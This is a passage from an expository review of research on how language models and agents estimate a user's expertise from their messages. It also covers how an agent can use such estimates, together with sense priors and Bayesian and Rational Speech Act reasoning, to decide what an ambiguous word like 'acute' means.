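- The evidence-based prompt told the model to list the technical phrases that the user had introduced, then judge from those.
- The incremental prompt went through the conversation one message at a time and let the model raise its estimate or keep it, but never lower it.

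The researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on all three prompts, with and without three labelled examples from the same product category, for a total of twelve results. They also trained two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and ModernBERT, on 310 of the dialogues and tested them on the other 205.

Accuracy, the share of people who get the right label, is a poor score here because most people are intermediate. A program could do well by ignoring the conversation and always answering "intermediate". The researchers therefore also reported *macro-F1*, which gives each level equal weight. For each level $k$, it combines precision $P_k$, the share of people given that label who really belong there, with recall $R_k$, the share of people at that level whom the model finds:

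$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k + R_k} \qquad\qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{F1_{\text{novice}} + F1_{\text{intermediate}} + F1_{\text{expert}}}{3}$$

If 60% of people are intermediate, always answering "intermediate" gives a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1 for that level, so its F1 is 0.75. The F1 for novices and experts is zero because this strategy never predicts either level. The macro-F1, which is the average of the three F1 scores, is therefore 0.25. Guessing at random in the right proportions (20% novice, 60% intermediate, 20% expert) would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33.

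| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, evidence-based prompt, no examples | 0.417 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.3, evidence-based prompt, three examples | 0.213 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, evidence-based prompt, three examples | 0.417 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.3, holistic prompt, three examples | 0.490 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.519 | 0.286 |
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.524 | 0.353 |
| *Always "intermediate"* | *0.60* | *0.25* |
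| *Random guesses in proportion* | *0.44* | *0.33* |

The two rows in italics are calculated on the assumption that the test dialogues have the same proportions as the whole collection. If so, none of the fourteen results is as accurate as always answering "intermediate". ModernBERT came closest by answering "intermediate" most of the time. The best macro-F1, 0.382, is only slightly above random guessing, and some of that margin could be luck because the test used only a few hundred dialogues.

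The table also shows how sensitive the method is to the prompt. Adding three examples to Llama's evidence-based prompt cut its accuracy by about half, from 0.417 to 0.213. Adding three examples to its holistic prompt raised accuracy from 0.354 to 0.490 but hardly changed the macro-F1, so the gain probably came from the model answering "intermediate" more often.

These results may understate what a model can do. The prompt defined a novice as someone with "no independent technical knowledge" and an expert as someone who uses domain terms independently, but the labels were based on rank. The top fifth of an online panel on smartwatches may contain few people whom an engineer would call experts, so a model that applied the prompt's definitions correctly could still get the wrong answer. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-4.1 mini, which dates from April 2025, and Llama 3.3, which is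 older. Doctors and patients also probably differ more in how they write about illness than keen and casual cyclists do in how they write about bicycles.

When Llama's best version was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring level. For example, it confused novices with intermediates more often than with experts. Kostric and colleagues conclude that models can make broad distinctions but struggle with fine ones. They present their results as evidence that the task is feasible, not as a measure of how well models would perform in practice.

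### Against people's own ratings

*ExPerT* reports much better figures, treating people's self-ratings as the truth. The researchers recruited 40 students, 13 or 14 each from chemistry, computer science and business. Every student used a chatbot to investigate three topics for 25 minutes each: molecular symmetry, process scheduling in operating systems, and the accounts of companies with subsidiaries. Before sending each query, they rated their familiarity with its subject on a five-level scale from "Novice" to "Expert". The study collected 1,270 queries.

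GPT-4.1 then estimated the rating for each query. It received the query's text and a summary of how the student typed each word, including how long they held the keys, the gaps between keys, the typing speed and the number of corrections. It also received ten other queries from the same student, with the student's rating for each.

The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and measured the average distance between the estimate and the student's rating. ExPerT's estimates were off by 0.398 levels. The error rose to 0.488 when it used the text but no typing data, and to 0.790 when it used typing data but no text.

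Two queries show how text and typing behavior each improved the model's estimates. A student who claimed to be an expert wrote "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". From the text alone, the model answered "Novice" because it treated a request for everything as a beginner's request. Given the added information that the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it answered "Expert". A self-described beginner in chemistry also typed fluently, and from the typing alone the model answered "Proficient", which was too high. Given the text as well, it correctly answered "Beginner".

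For comparison, the researchers ran four earlier methods on the same data, and the best of these missed by 1.162 levels. That looks like a huge improvement until one considers the simplest possible method. The 1,270 ratings consisted of 651 Novice, 245 Beginner, 209 Intermediate, 120 Proficient and 45 Expert. A program that ignored every query and always answered "Novice" would miss by this much on average:

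$$\frac{245 \times 1 + 209 \times 2 + 120 \times 3 + 45 \times 4}{1270} \approx 0.95$$

All four earlier methods did worse than the constant answer. ExPerT's reported 65.7% reduction in error is relative to a method that did worse than the constant answer. Relative to the constant answer itself, the reduction is about 58%, which is still large.

But the improvement may not all come from reading the new query. The students sent about 32 queries each on average, so the ten rated examples amount to nearly a third of what a typical student wrote. The prompt tells the model to work out the student's usual level from those examples first, and by default to move no more than one level away from it. A program that always repeated the median of the ten ratings might also do quite well. Without comparing the model to such a program, we can't tell how much the wording and typing of a new query add to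 what the examples already show.

An agent talking to a stranger has no such examples. When the researchers replaced them with queries from other students, the estimates got worse. They attribute this to differences in how people type, which were large when all the students typed the same paragraph. The figure of 0.398 therefore applies to someone who has already rated themselves ten times, not to a principal who opens a patient list and types one instruction.

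The estimates were also least reliable for experts. The F1 was 0.856 for "Novice" but 0.429 for "Expert". The 95% confidence interval for "Expert" was wide, from 0.27 to 0.57, because few queries had that label. This is a problem for an agent that relies on recognizing experts to decide whether someone means a term in its specialist sense.

#### Two studies that disagree about self-ratings

After the tasks, the students took a nine-question quiz on each topic. Those who had called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7, while novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8. In chemistry, the averages were 7.3 and 5.1. Self-ratings matched knowledge reasonably well in this study, although they barely did in RecQuest.

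The difference may be due to the subject matter. A chemistry student can judge her knowledge by her exam results and her classmates, and she knows she hasn't studied company accounts. Someone who owns three pairs of running shoes has little to check their knowledge against. The quiz also came after 25 minutes of learning about the topic, so it measured what students had just learned as well as what they already knew. If the subject matter does explain the difference, statements like "I'm a physiotherapist" or "I've never worked in health" should be fairly reliable, and "I know a lot about back pain" less so.

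A self-rating also goes out of date. Some students raised theirs during a session as a topic became familiar, and others lowered theirs when they met an unexpected concept. A single rating at the start of a conversation would not have reflected either change.

#### Seven years of workplace messages

In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested whether more text from the same person improves the estimates. They used 27,188 messages that 43 people had posted over more than seven years in one company's workspace on the chat service Slack. Seven models read the logs, picked out technical terms and names, and graded each person's knowledge of each term as known, maybe known or unknown. The researchers averaged the grades from different channels. They reached 27 of the 43 people, who rated their own knowledge of the extracted terms from 0 to 100 without seeing the models'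 estimates.

Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, missing the self-ratings by 21 points on average, and half of its errors were 15 points or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 23 points, the two Claude models by 27 and 28, and the three OpenAI models by about 33. The comparison again lacks a baseline that always guesses the same number. If the self-ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would have missed by 25 points on average, and only the two Gemini models would have done better. The real ratings were probably less evenly spread, so the 25-point figure is a rough guide.

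The 27 participants had posted between 3 and 10,819 messages each, with a median of 208. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated expertise poorly for people with very few messages, but beyond that its errors didn't fall steadily as the logs grew. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of what people post at work is acknowledgement, small talk and scheduling, which shows little about technical knowledge. People also know things they never mention in chat.

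The grading scale may have made the errors larger. The prompt defined "unknown" as "insufficient evidence of knowledge", so a model had to give the lowest grade both to people who didn't know a term and to people who hadn't shown whether they did. An agent that confused the two would treat a consultant who has typed only "thanks" as a layperson, when it should keep its starting estimate.

Even so, the study is unusual in estimating knowledge of particular terms, which makes its estimates more relevant to interpreting "acute" than an estimate of overall expertise would be. But participants rated how well they knew each term themselves, so someone could give "acute" 90 out of 100 while believing it means "severe".

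### Against an annotator or an assigned role

Human annotation requires only the transcript, so it suits very large collections. The classifier in *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which labelled Bing Copilot conversations on five levels of expertise, relies on such human checks. But the annotator sees the same words as the model. If both mistake a ward clerk for a nurse because of the clerk's abbreviations, they will agree and both be wrong. High agreement therefore shows only that the model's estimates match people's judgments of the same cues.

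*ExPerT* gives some idea of how far such labels can be from people's own ratings, because it tested that classifier's prompt as one of four earlier methods. The prompt's estimates for the students' queries differed from the students' self-ratings by 1.307 levels. The estimates clustered around "Intermediate", while about half of the queries came from students who considered themselves novices on the subject.

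Researchers can avoid judging people's real expertise by assigning each participant an expertise level to play. *Clarify User Expertise* did this with people and simulated users, on a five-level scale. Given only a user's first question, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro identified the assigned level 16% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The experiment's design made this poor result almost inevitable. The questions came from existing sets of exam questions, and the researchers assigned the expertise levels separately. A question about quantum mechanics had the same wording whether the person asking it was supposed to be a novice or an expert, so it contained no evidence of that person's level. The experiment therefore resembles the case in which someone pastes a question from elsewhere, and it doesn't measure how much people reveal about their expertise when they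 write in their own words.

The models' behavior without evidence is more informative. They could answer "Unknown", and GPT-4o did so for 28% of the questions in one set and 83% in the other. DeepSeek V4-Pro, asked directly for a level, never did. GPT-4o also gave different answers when the researchers repeated the same question five times. Its consistency, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), was 0.41 on one set and 0.31 on the other. An agent's designer could easily use this by running the model several times on the same message. If the runs return different levels, the message probably doesn't contain enough evidence to determine the person's expertise. Matching levels don't show that the evidence is sufficient, because a model can repeat a groundless answer every time.

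With human participants, accuracy rose to between 56% and 77% after the system asked an average of 1.2 follow-up questions. But the participants were playing assigned levels of expertise, using a list of concepts that someone at that level should know. People told to play a novice probably give clearer signs of it than real novices do, so accuracy is likely to be lower for ordinary users.

### Estimates that a model forms unasked

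In all these studies, researchers asked a model to estimate a person's level of expertise. A model may also represent that expertise internally when it is only answering a question or sorting a list, and this could affect what it does even if the reply never mentions it. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as a person's expertise, from the numbers a model computes as it reads. Probes can also be used to show users what a model has inferred about them.

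In one small, informal experiment, a probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, distinguished expert from novice questions about Python with an accuracy of 0.883. ChatGPT wrote all 400 questions used to train and test the probe. Probes at the earliest layers also scored highly, which suggests that they detected surface patterns such as particular words. Given only punctuation, the probe returned "expert" with complete confidence, and it worked poorly in chats of several turns. The experimenter also asked the chat version of Gemma four increasingly expert questions in a single conversation and had it rate the user's expertise after each one. It answered "novice" every time, even when it was allowed to explain its answer and added at the end that the user was moving beyond that level.

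The suspicion about surface patterns has some support from better-controlled work. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows two other numbers. The *floor* is how well simple features of the input predict the same thing, and the *ceiling* is how well anything could predict it from the full input. Garg measures all three with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, and calculates how much of the available room the probe has covered:

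$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg re-examined four published probing studies, including one on users' demographics, by comparing their results with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Without that baseline, a high probing score is weak evidence that a model has inferred anything about the person beyond the words they used.

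The ceiling also matters when a score is low. In one of Garg's tests, on models that combine the results of simulated studies, a change in the data cut the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data had become less informative, and the probe still achieved about four-fifths of what was possible. RecQuest's low scores could have the same cause if ten messages about running shoes don't contain enough evidence to rank their author's expertise. The two trained classifiers did no better than the prompts on macro-F1, which fits that explanation, but 310 training dialogues are too few to settle it.

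#### Whether a first impression lasts

Gemma's repeated estimate of "novice" looks like a first impression that later evidence couldn't change, but an experiment on a different attribute offers another explanation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* studied how Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, represents a user's age group (child, adolescent, adult or older adult). In the test conversations, a new user took over after two messages. In half of them, the first user announced the change, for example when a child said that his mother was taking over the computer. In the other half, the new user started typing without saying so.

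After an announcement, a probe on the model's activations switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took zero to two turns on average, depending on the age group. But when the experimenter asked the model directly which age group a user belonged to, it mostly answered "child", regardless of the user's actual age group.

If Gemma has a similar habit with expertise, it might have answered "novice" even if the first question came from an expert. The experiment would also have needed a conversation that began with expert questions to show that the early messages were still determining Gemma's answer. The two results are consistent if a model's internal estimate changes quickly while its stated answer falls back on a default. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the probe for age responds mostly to the words of the latest message,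 so its estimate appears to change whenever the vocabulary does.

Both experiments used small models much less capable than those of 2026, and only the Gemma experiment concerned expertise. They do not show whether a current model revises an early judgement of someone's knowledge as quickly as the evidence warrants.

Some systems are designed to revise their estimates slowly. RecQuest's incremental prompt never allowed the estimated level to fall, a rule the researchers chose for stability. Under that rule, if a principal used clinical abbreviations and then asked what "idiopathic" means, the agent could not lower its estimate. An estimate that follows the latest message has the opposite fault, because it would drop when a consultant typed "ok thanks, do that", though on a ward with shared logins it would at least adjust when a clerk took over the keyboard.

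An estimate of expertise should change according to the strength of the new evidence, which the number of turns doesn't measure. An experimenter could test how a model weighs evidence by giving it the same messages in different orders. If the person learned nothing during the conversation and the messages make equal sense in any order, the final estimate should be the same. A model that estimates a higher level when the expert-sounding message comes first is giving too much weight to its first impression.

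### A short conversation with a stranger

RecQuest most closely matches the situation of an agent that has exchanged about ten messages with someone it knows nothing about. The tested models picked the correct expertise level out of three between a fifth and a half of the time. Guessing from how common each level is would have been at least as accurate. An agent with only one short message would probably do worse than the tested models, unless the message contains a clue as strong as a rare abbreviation or a job title.

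A rough calculation shows how much such a label should change an agent's estimate. If a fifth of people are experts, a classifier that labels 40% of real experts as experts, but also 20% of everyone else, has an F1 of about 0.36 for that level, close to RecQuest's best macro-F1. The likelihood ratio of its "expert" label is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. The patient-list agent began with a probability of 0.2 that its principal was a clinician. A label of that quality would raise the probability to only about 0.33, and the absence of the label would lower it to 0.16. These numbers stay the same even if the model explains its label fluently and confidently.

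Expertise could be easier to estimate in hospitals than in shoe shops. A registrar and a patient's relative differ far more in their knowledge of medicine than RecQuest's top and bottom fifths did in their knowledge of smartwatches, and a current model may well tell them apart from a few sentences. The people in between, such as ward clerks, finance managers and long-term patients, are likely to remain difficult to place, and their use of "acute" is also the hardest to predict.

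The agent also needs to tell which field someone comes from. Apart from the Slack study, these studies don't show how well a model can do that, because they fixed the subject in advance and covered only how much the person knew about it. An expertise estimate should consist of probabilities, but the studies scored single levels or grades, so none of them tested whether a model that is 80% sure of its answer is right 80% of the time.

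## How an expertise estimate changes the choice of sense

An agent that thinks its principal is probably a clinician still has to work out what that person means by "acute". For this it needs *sense priors*, which are the probabilities that a given kind of speaker means each sense of a term, before the agent considers the particular sentence and task. In an invented example, clinicians mean recent onset by "acute" 90% of the time, and everyone else means it 20% of the time.

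The agent multiplies each kind of speaker's sense prior by the probability that the principal is that kind of speaker, then adds the results:

$$P(s \mid e) = \sum_k P(s \mid k)\,P(k \mid e)$$

Here $s$ is a sense, $k$ is a kind of speaker and $e$ is the evidence about the person. The principal who used clinical vocabulary and mentioned ward work had a 0.69 probability of being a clinician, so the probability that this person means recent onset is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 0.68. (Its closeness to 0.69 is a coincidence.) For a principal the agent knows nothing about, the clinician probability is 0.2 and the sum is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. "Put the acute cases at the top" therefore probably refers to onset when the likely clinician types it, and to severity when the unknown principal does.

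The evidence affects the choice of sense less than it affects the estimate of profession. The two signals multiplied the odds that the principal was a clinician by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25, but multiplied the odds of recent onset by only about 4, from 0.52 to 2.2. The effect is weaker because some clinicians use the word to mean "severe" and some non-clinicians use it to mean "recent". Even proof that the principal was a clinician would raise the probability of recent onset only to 0.9. If both groups used the word the same way, the agent could ignore profession.

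### How much the task contributes

The agent next applies Bayes' rule to the rest of the sentence and the task, which together are $c$:

$$\frac{P(s \mid e, c)}{P(\text{not } s \mid e, c)} = \frac{P(s \mid e)}{P(\text{not } s \mid e)} \times \frac{P(c \mid s)}{P(c \mid \text{not } s)}$$

The original patient list had both a date of onset and a severity score, so it gave the agent little reason to prefer either sense. Suppose instead that the spreadsheet has a column for the date of onset and no severity score. Someone who wanted the sickest patients first would be less likely to ask for that from a list with nothing to rank them by. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of recent onset, the probabilities change as follows:

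| What the agent knows about the principal | Recent onset, before the task | Recent onset, after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly not a clinician | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Nothing (clinician probability 0.2) | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Clinical vocabulary and ward work (0.69) | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Certainly a clinician | 0.90 | 0.96 |

For the unknown principal, the missing column is enough to make recent onset the more likely sense. An agent can check the column headings quickly, while estimating expertise is slow and unreliable. An "expert" label about as good as the best ones in RecQuest would put the probability that the principal is a clinician at 0.33. That alone would raise the probability of recent onset from 0.34 to only 0.43, so severity would still be the better guess.

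When the task evidence is stronger, the person's expertise hardly affects the choice of sense. If the likelihood ratio were 40 instead of 3, the probability that "acute" meant recent onset would be 0.91 even for someone who was certainly not a clinician. A few more words in the instruction, such as "newest first", could easily have that effect. Kilgarriff describes a document search experiment in which Sanderson merged pairs of unrelated words, such as "banana" and "kalashnikov", into single artificial words with two meanings. This did little harm to the search results, and in longer queries the words tended to clarify one another. Kilgarriff's account suggests that working out senses is probably worthwhile only for very short queries. The instruction about acute cases has only seven words, and the other six don't help to show what "acute" means.

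The ratio of 3 also assumes that the principal knows what the spreadsheet contains. A visitor who has never opened it might ask for the sickest patients first without realising that nobody has scored them. For that person, the missing column is no evidence about what "acute" means, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. The agent should give the missing column full weight only if the principal seems to know the spreadsheet.

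The agent can also use the same figures in reverse, to infer a person's expertise from the sense they meant. If the principal who has a 0.69 probability of being a clinician objects that the sickest people should come first, the agent learns that "acute" meant severe. In the example, 10% of clinicians and 80% of other people use the word that way, so the odds that the principal is a clinician fall by a factor of eight, from 2.25 to 0.28, and the probability falls to 0.22.

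### Where sense priors come from

One way to find sense priors is to ask people what a word means to them. The focus groups with clinicians and lay people in the West Midlands did this for "acute", but they were too small to give percentages. A larger survey could, but it would probably measure how people understand the word when they read or hear it. An agent needs to know what people mean when they type it, which can be different. For instance, the clinicians in those groups avoided the word with patients, so their survey answers wouldn't show how they use it with an assistant.

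A sense prior can also come from a field's own text. Lucy and colleagues measured the probability of each sense given the field across scientific abstracts, which gives a sense prior for people writing abstracts in that field. A language model presumably learns something similar from its training text. But a prior taken from published medical writing will probably overstate how often doctors use the field sense when they type to an agent.

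The choice of groups can matter as much as the percentages. In the example, the 20% for "everyone else" is an average over a group that includes visitors, finance managers and ward clerks. After a principal has used clinical vocabulary and mentioned ward work, the non-clinicians who remain plausible are mostly people like ward clerks, who read clinical notes all day. If they mean recent onset half the time, the probability of that sense is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.78, instead of 0.68. The evidence about the person therefore changes the sense prior the agent should use for non-clinicians, as well as the probability that the person is a clinician.

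#### What people want and how they word it

A sense prior combines two probabilities: how often people of a given kind want a particular thing, and how often they choose this word to ask for it. In the following invented figures, both groups want the same orderings equally often:

| | Clinicians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Want the most recent cases first | 25% | 25% |
| Say "acute" when they want that | 54% | 12% |
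| Want the sickest patients first | 75% | 75% |
| Say "acute" when they want that | 2% | 16% |
| Requests with "acute" that mean recent onset | 90% | 20% |

Among 1,000 requests from clinicians, 250 are for the most recent cases, and 135 of those contain "acute". The other 750 are for the sickest patients, and only 15 of those contain it. So 135 of the 150 requests containing "acute", or 90%, are for the most recent cases, even though only a quarter of all the requests are. This is because clinicians usually use another word for the sickest patients.

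The Rational Speech Act framework is a family of mathematical models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other, and central to it are the words a speaker could have used but didn't. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain this with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can use only one word to pick out an object. Taken literally, "blue" fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, while no single word fits only the blue square. A listener who takes this into account and hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

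The listener in this framework uses the rule

$$P(m \mid u) \propto P(m)\,P(u \mid m)$$

where $m$ is the intended message and $u$ is what the speaker said. The table applies the same rule to each group separately. A clinician who wanted the sickest patients first could have said "severe" and would probably have done so, much as the speaker would have said "circle". Someone who doesn't know the clinical sense has less reason to choose "severe" over "acute".

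Scontras and colleagues also point out that a strong enough expectation can override this reasoning. If the listener already thought the speaker was far more likely to want the blue circle, "blue" could still refer to the circle. Similarly, if this ward almost always sorts patients by severity, even a clinician's "acute" might mean severe.

### Speakers with different dictionaries

The simplest Rational Speech Act models assume everyone shares one dictionary. Models with *lexical uncertainty* instead use the probability distribution over meanings that Murthy and colleagues describe. The uncertainty varies from word to word, so a listener can be surer of what a stranger means by "dog" than by a piece of jargon.

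A sense prior of 0.2 for "acute" meaning recent onset can describe two situations. One person in five might always use the word that way while the other four never do, or everyone might use it that way a fifth of the time. The first use of the word looks the same in both cases, but a correction settles what this principal means from then on only if people are consistent. If their usage varies from one occasion to the next, the agent should expect to be unsure again the next time the word comes up.

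In their colour experiment, Murthy and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking each participant to choose a colour for every word twice. They concluded that individuals are uncertain about their own answers, not just that their answers differ from other people's. People may well be more consistent about a technical word than about the colour of fairness, because they have learned the word's definition, as a physiotherapist has with "acute". In a second experiment, pairs of participants communicated about words using only colours. They did badly at first on words whose colours vary from person to person, but improved quickly as they settled on shared choices.

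Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, developed a model that covers both the individual and the group. One of their examples is a doctor who tells a new patient about a "sclerotic aorta". The doctor shouldn't assume that the patient gives the phrase its medical school meaning, but can be more confident about a new colleague. The model has two levels. The upper level, $\Theta$, represents what people in a community generally mean by their words, including how much they vary. The lower level, $\phi_k$, is the dictionary of one particular partner $k$. After some conversation with that partner, $D_k$, the listener updates both:

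$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\,P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

The first term on the right measures how well a possible dictionary explains what the partner has said so far. The other two represent what the listener expected based on the community. At the start of a conversation there is no $D_k$, so the listener relies on the community. As evidence builds up, the listener comes to rely on the partner's own usage instead. The model can also give older evidence less weight, in case the partner's usage changes.

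In the patient-list example, the principal's objection that the sickest people should come first lowered the probability that the principal is a clinician to 0.22. An agent that used only that figure would calculate a probability of 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.35 that the next "acute" means recent onset. That is too high if people use the word consistently, because the principal has just shown that they mean severe. In the two-level model, the objection also changes the agent's estimate of the principal's dictionary, so the agent would expect the principal to mean severe again.

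An agent can also use what it learns from one user to predict what the next will mean. Suppose it treats its 90% figure for clinicians as if it came from ten people, nine of whom meant "recent onset". It then works on a ward where four of the first five clinicians mean "severe". Ten of the fifteen have now meant "recent onset", so the figure for the sixth clinician should be about 67%. The agent could do this only if it kept a record from one user to the next, since a language model's parameters don't normally change between conversations.

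Human behaviour is consistent with keeping the two levels apart. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, speakers went back to longer descriptions when a newcomer replaced their listener after six rounds. Hawkins and colleagues think the speakers had treated their short labels as specific to the first partner. They also describe a study by Fay and others in which groups of eight people played a drawing game in changing pairs. Players started almost afresh with their first few new partners, but with later partners they began with the drawings that had worked before. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this study had only four groups.

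The basic model has no level for professions, but Hawkins and colleagues say it can include extra levels for sub-communities. "Clinicians" and "ward clerks" would then form a level between the individual and the whole community, and the sense priors in the patient-list example would belong to that level. A more serious limitation for an agent is that, in the games the model simulates, both players learn after every turn what the speaker meant and what the listener chose. A principal who skims a sorted list and closes it gives the agent no such feedback, and the agent might wrongly record the silence as agreement.

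### When listeners discount the exact words

The calculation so far has treated a clinician's "acute" as equally good evidence whichever clinician types it. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, add the possibility that some people's words are a less reliable guide to what they mean. They describe a conversational partner with three parameters:

- *Identity* ($\Pi$) covers attributes such as age, gender and dialect. It sets what such a person typically means and which words they typically use for it.
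- *Fidelity* ($\Phi$) is how reliably the person's words keep to those typical forms.
- *Knowledge* ($\Lambda$) is how closely the person's messages keep to what a knowledgeable person of that identity would mean.

The listener combines them in the same way as before:

$$P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda) \propto P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi)\;P(m; \Pi, \Lambda)$$

The first term, the *channel*, is the probability that this partner would use these words to convey this message. The second, the *message prior*, is the probability that this partner would mean to convey this message, whatever words they used.

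A speaker's identity can affect either the channel or the message prior. Wu and Cai illustrate the channel with "bonnet". British speakers call the cover of a car engine a bonnet and Americans call it a hood, so an American who says "bonnet" probably means a hat. Their example for the message prior is "foundation". Men and women use the same word for make-up and for the base of a building, but a listener who hears a woman's voice finds make-up the more likely topic. In the invented table, "acute" works like "bonnet", because clinicians and others want the same things and differ only in how they ask. "Discharge" is closer to "foundation". Nurses and electricians would both use the word for a patient or a battery, but a nurse is more likely to be talking about a patient and an electrician about a battery.

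Fidelity changes how much the words count. In Wu and Cai's model, the channel is a mixture of a faithful part, with weight $\Phi$, and a random part, with weight $1 - \Phi$, in which the person might use any form at all. The invented figures for clinicians can show the effect. Suppose an agent thinks that a particular clinician, perhaps one working in a second language, picks words reliably half the time and otherwise picks at random from ten words. The probability of saying "acute" for the most recent cases is then half of 54% plus half of 10%, or 32%. For the sickest patients it is half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. The probability that "acute" means recent onset becomes

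$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.32}{0.25 \times 0.32 + 0.75 \times 0.06} = 0.64$$

The probability that the clinician wants the most recent cases first was 0.9 when the agent trusted the clinician's wording completely. It would fall to 0.25, the share of all clinicians who want that order, if the agent gave the wording no weight. As an agent's trust in someone's command of the language falls, it relies more on what such people usually want and less on the word they typed. In one of Wu and Cai's illustrations, lowering fidelity from 0.92 to 0.18 reduces the weight of an utterance from odds of about seventy to one to about four to one.

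Listeners seem to discount words in this way. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Gibson and others with implausible sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, listeners more often concluded that the speaker had left out "to" and that the daughter received the candle. In an experiment by Lev-Ari, listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry". "Ferry" sounds the same as "fairy" in the local dialect, and the screen showed a mermaid but no fairy. When the speaker was not a native speaker, listeners more often relied on their expectations and chose the mermaid, although the speaker had meant the ferry and used the correct word.

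Low knowledge and low fidelity have different effects, though people might call both a lack of competence. Low knowledge flattens the message prior, so the listener has less idea what the person is likely to want. With the clinicians' figures, a completely flat prior would make the two orderings equally likely beforehand and raise the probability of recent onset from 0.9 to 0.96, because the agent would rely more on the word. Wu and Cai compare an experienced physician with a first-year medical student. A medically nonsensical remark is very surprising from the physician but less so from the student, who has the same topics but less command of them.

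Their distinction between identity and fidelity helps sort out what an expertise estimate should change. A patient's relative who always says "acute" for severe is reliable but uses a different dictionary, which in this model belongs to identity. Someone who picked the word up from a hospital letter last week, and uses it for either sense, has low fidelity for that word. An agent that lowered its trust in both people's wording would be right about the second person but would misjudge the relative, whose "acute" is good evidence of severity.

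Wu and Cai developed the model to explain how people talk with second-language speakers, children and machines, so applying it to expertise goes beyond its intended use. They also chose the settings that produce the numbers in their illustrations. The model gives each partner a single fidelity for all their language. A retired builder may use "acute" loosely but "tomorrow" and "delete" exactly, and an agent that discounted all his words because of "acute" would start second-guessing plain instructions. Finally, the model assumes that the listener has already decided who the partner is, so an agent that is only 69% sure it is talking to a clinician would have to run the calculation for each kind of speaker and average the results.

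### "Bonnet" in two accents

Much of the experimental evidence that a speaker's identity changes the sense of a word comes from studies of dialect. In a 2017 study that Wu and Cai summarise, Zhenguang Cai and others played single words to British listeners in a British or an American accent and asked for the first word that came to mind. Listeners more often gave a word related to cars when they heard "bonnet" in a British accent, and one related to hats when they heard it in an American accent.

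Listeners might have learned to connect one pronunciation with cars and another with hats, so the researchers altered the recordings to give the test words no clear accent and placed them among words spoken in one accent or the other. Listeners still gave the American meaning more often when the surrounding words were American. In a later study by Cai, speakers with different accents took turns in random order, and listeners shifted towards the dialect of whoever was speaking. An agent on a shared ward computer would need to adjust in the same way when a nurse takes over from a clerk, although it would have no voice to go by.

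#### The same test on ChatGPT and Vicuna

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, repeated the test on the version of ChatGPT available in December 2022 and on Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. The models couldn't hear an accent, so the researchers introduced the user in writing. The user was either a British English speaker living in London and studying at King's College London, or an American English speaker living in New York and studying at the City University of New York. The user then gave the model 36 words whose meanings differ between the dialects, one at a time, and asked for a word associated with each. The researchers ran each item 1,000 times.

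| Share of answers with the American sense | American user | British user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Both differences were much too large to be due to chance. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the original paper's example words, which the models might have seen in training. But ChatGPT gave the American sense less than half the time even to someone who had just said they were American. Compared with the British introduction, the American one multiplied the odds of the American sense by about 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3.3 for Vicuna. Averaging over 36 words tends to make such ratios smaller, so the shift for individual words may have been larger.

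Wu and Cai's model also includes a *partner weight*, which represents how much a listener takes the particular partner into account. Either a low partner weight or a strong default meaning for many of the words would explain ChatGPT's small shift, and the averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The models may not have represented a speaker at all. Cai and colleagues suggest that words such as "New York" in the recent text could make related American words more likely, including "hat" after "bonnet". If so, the model would respond to a mention of New York in much the same way whether the user lived there or was reading a novel set there.

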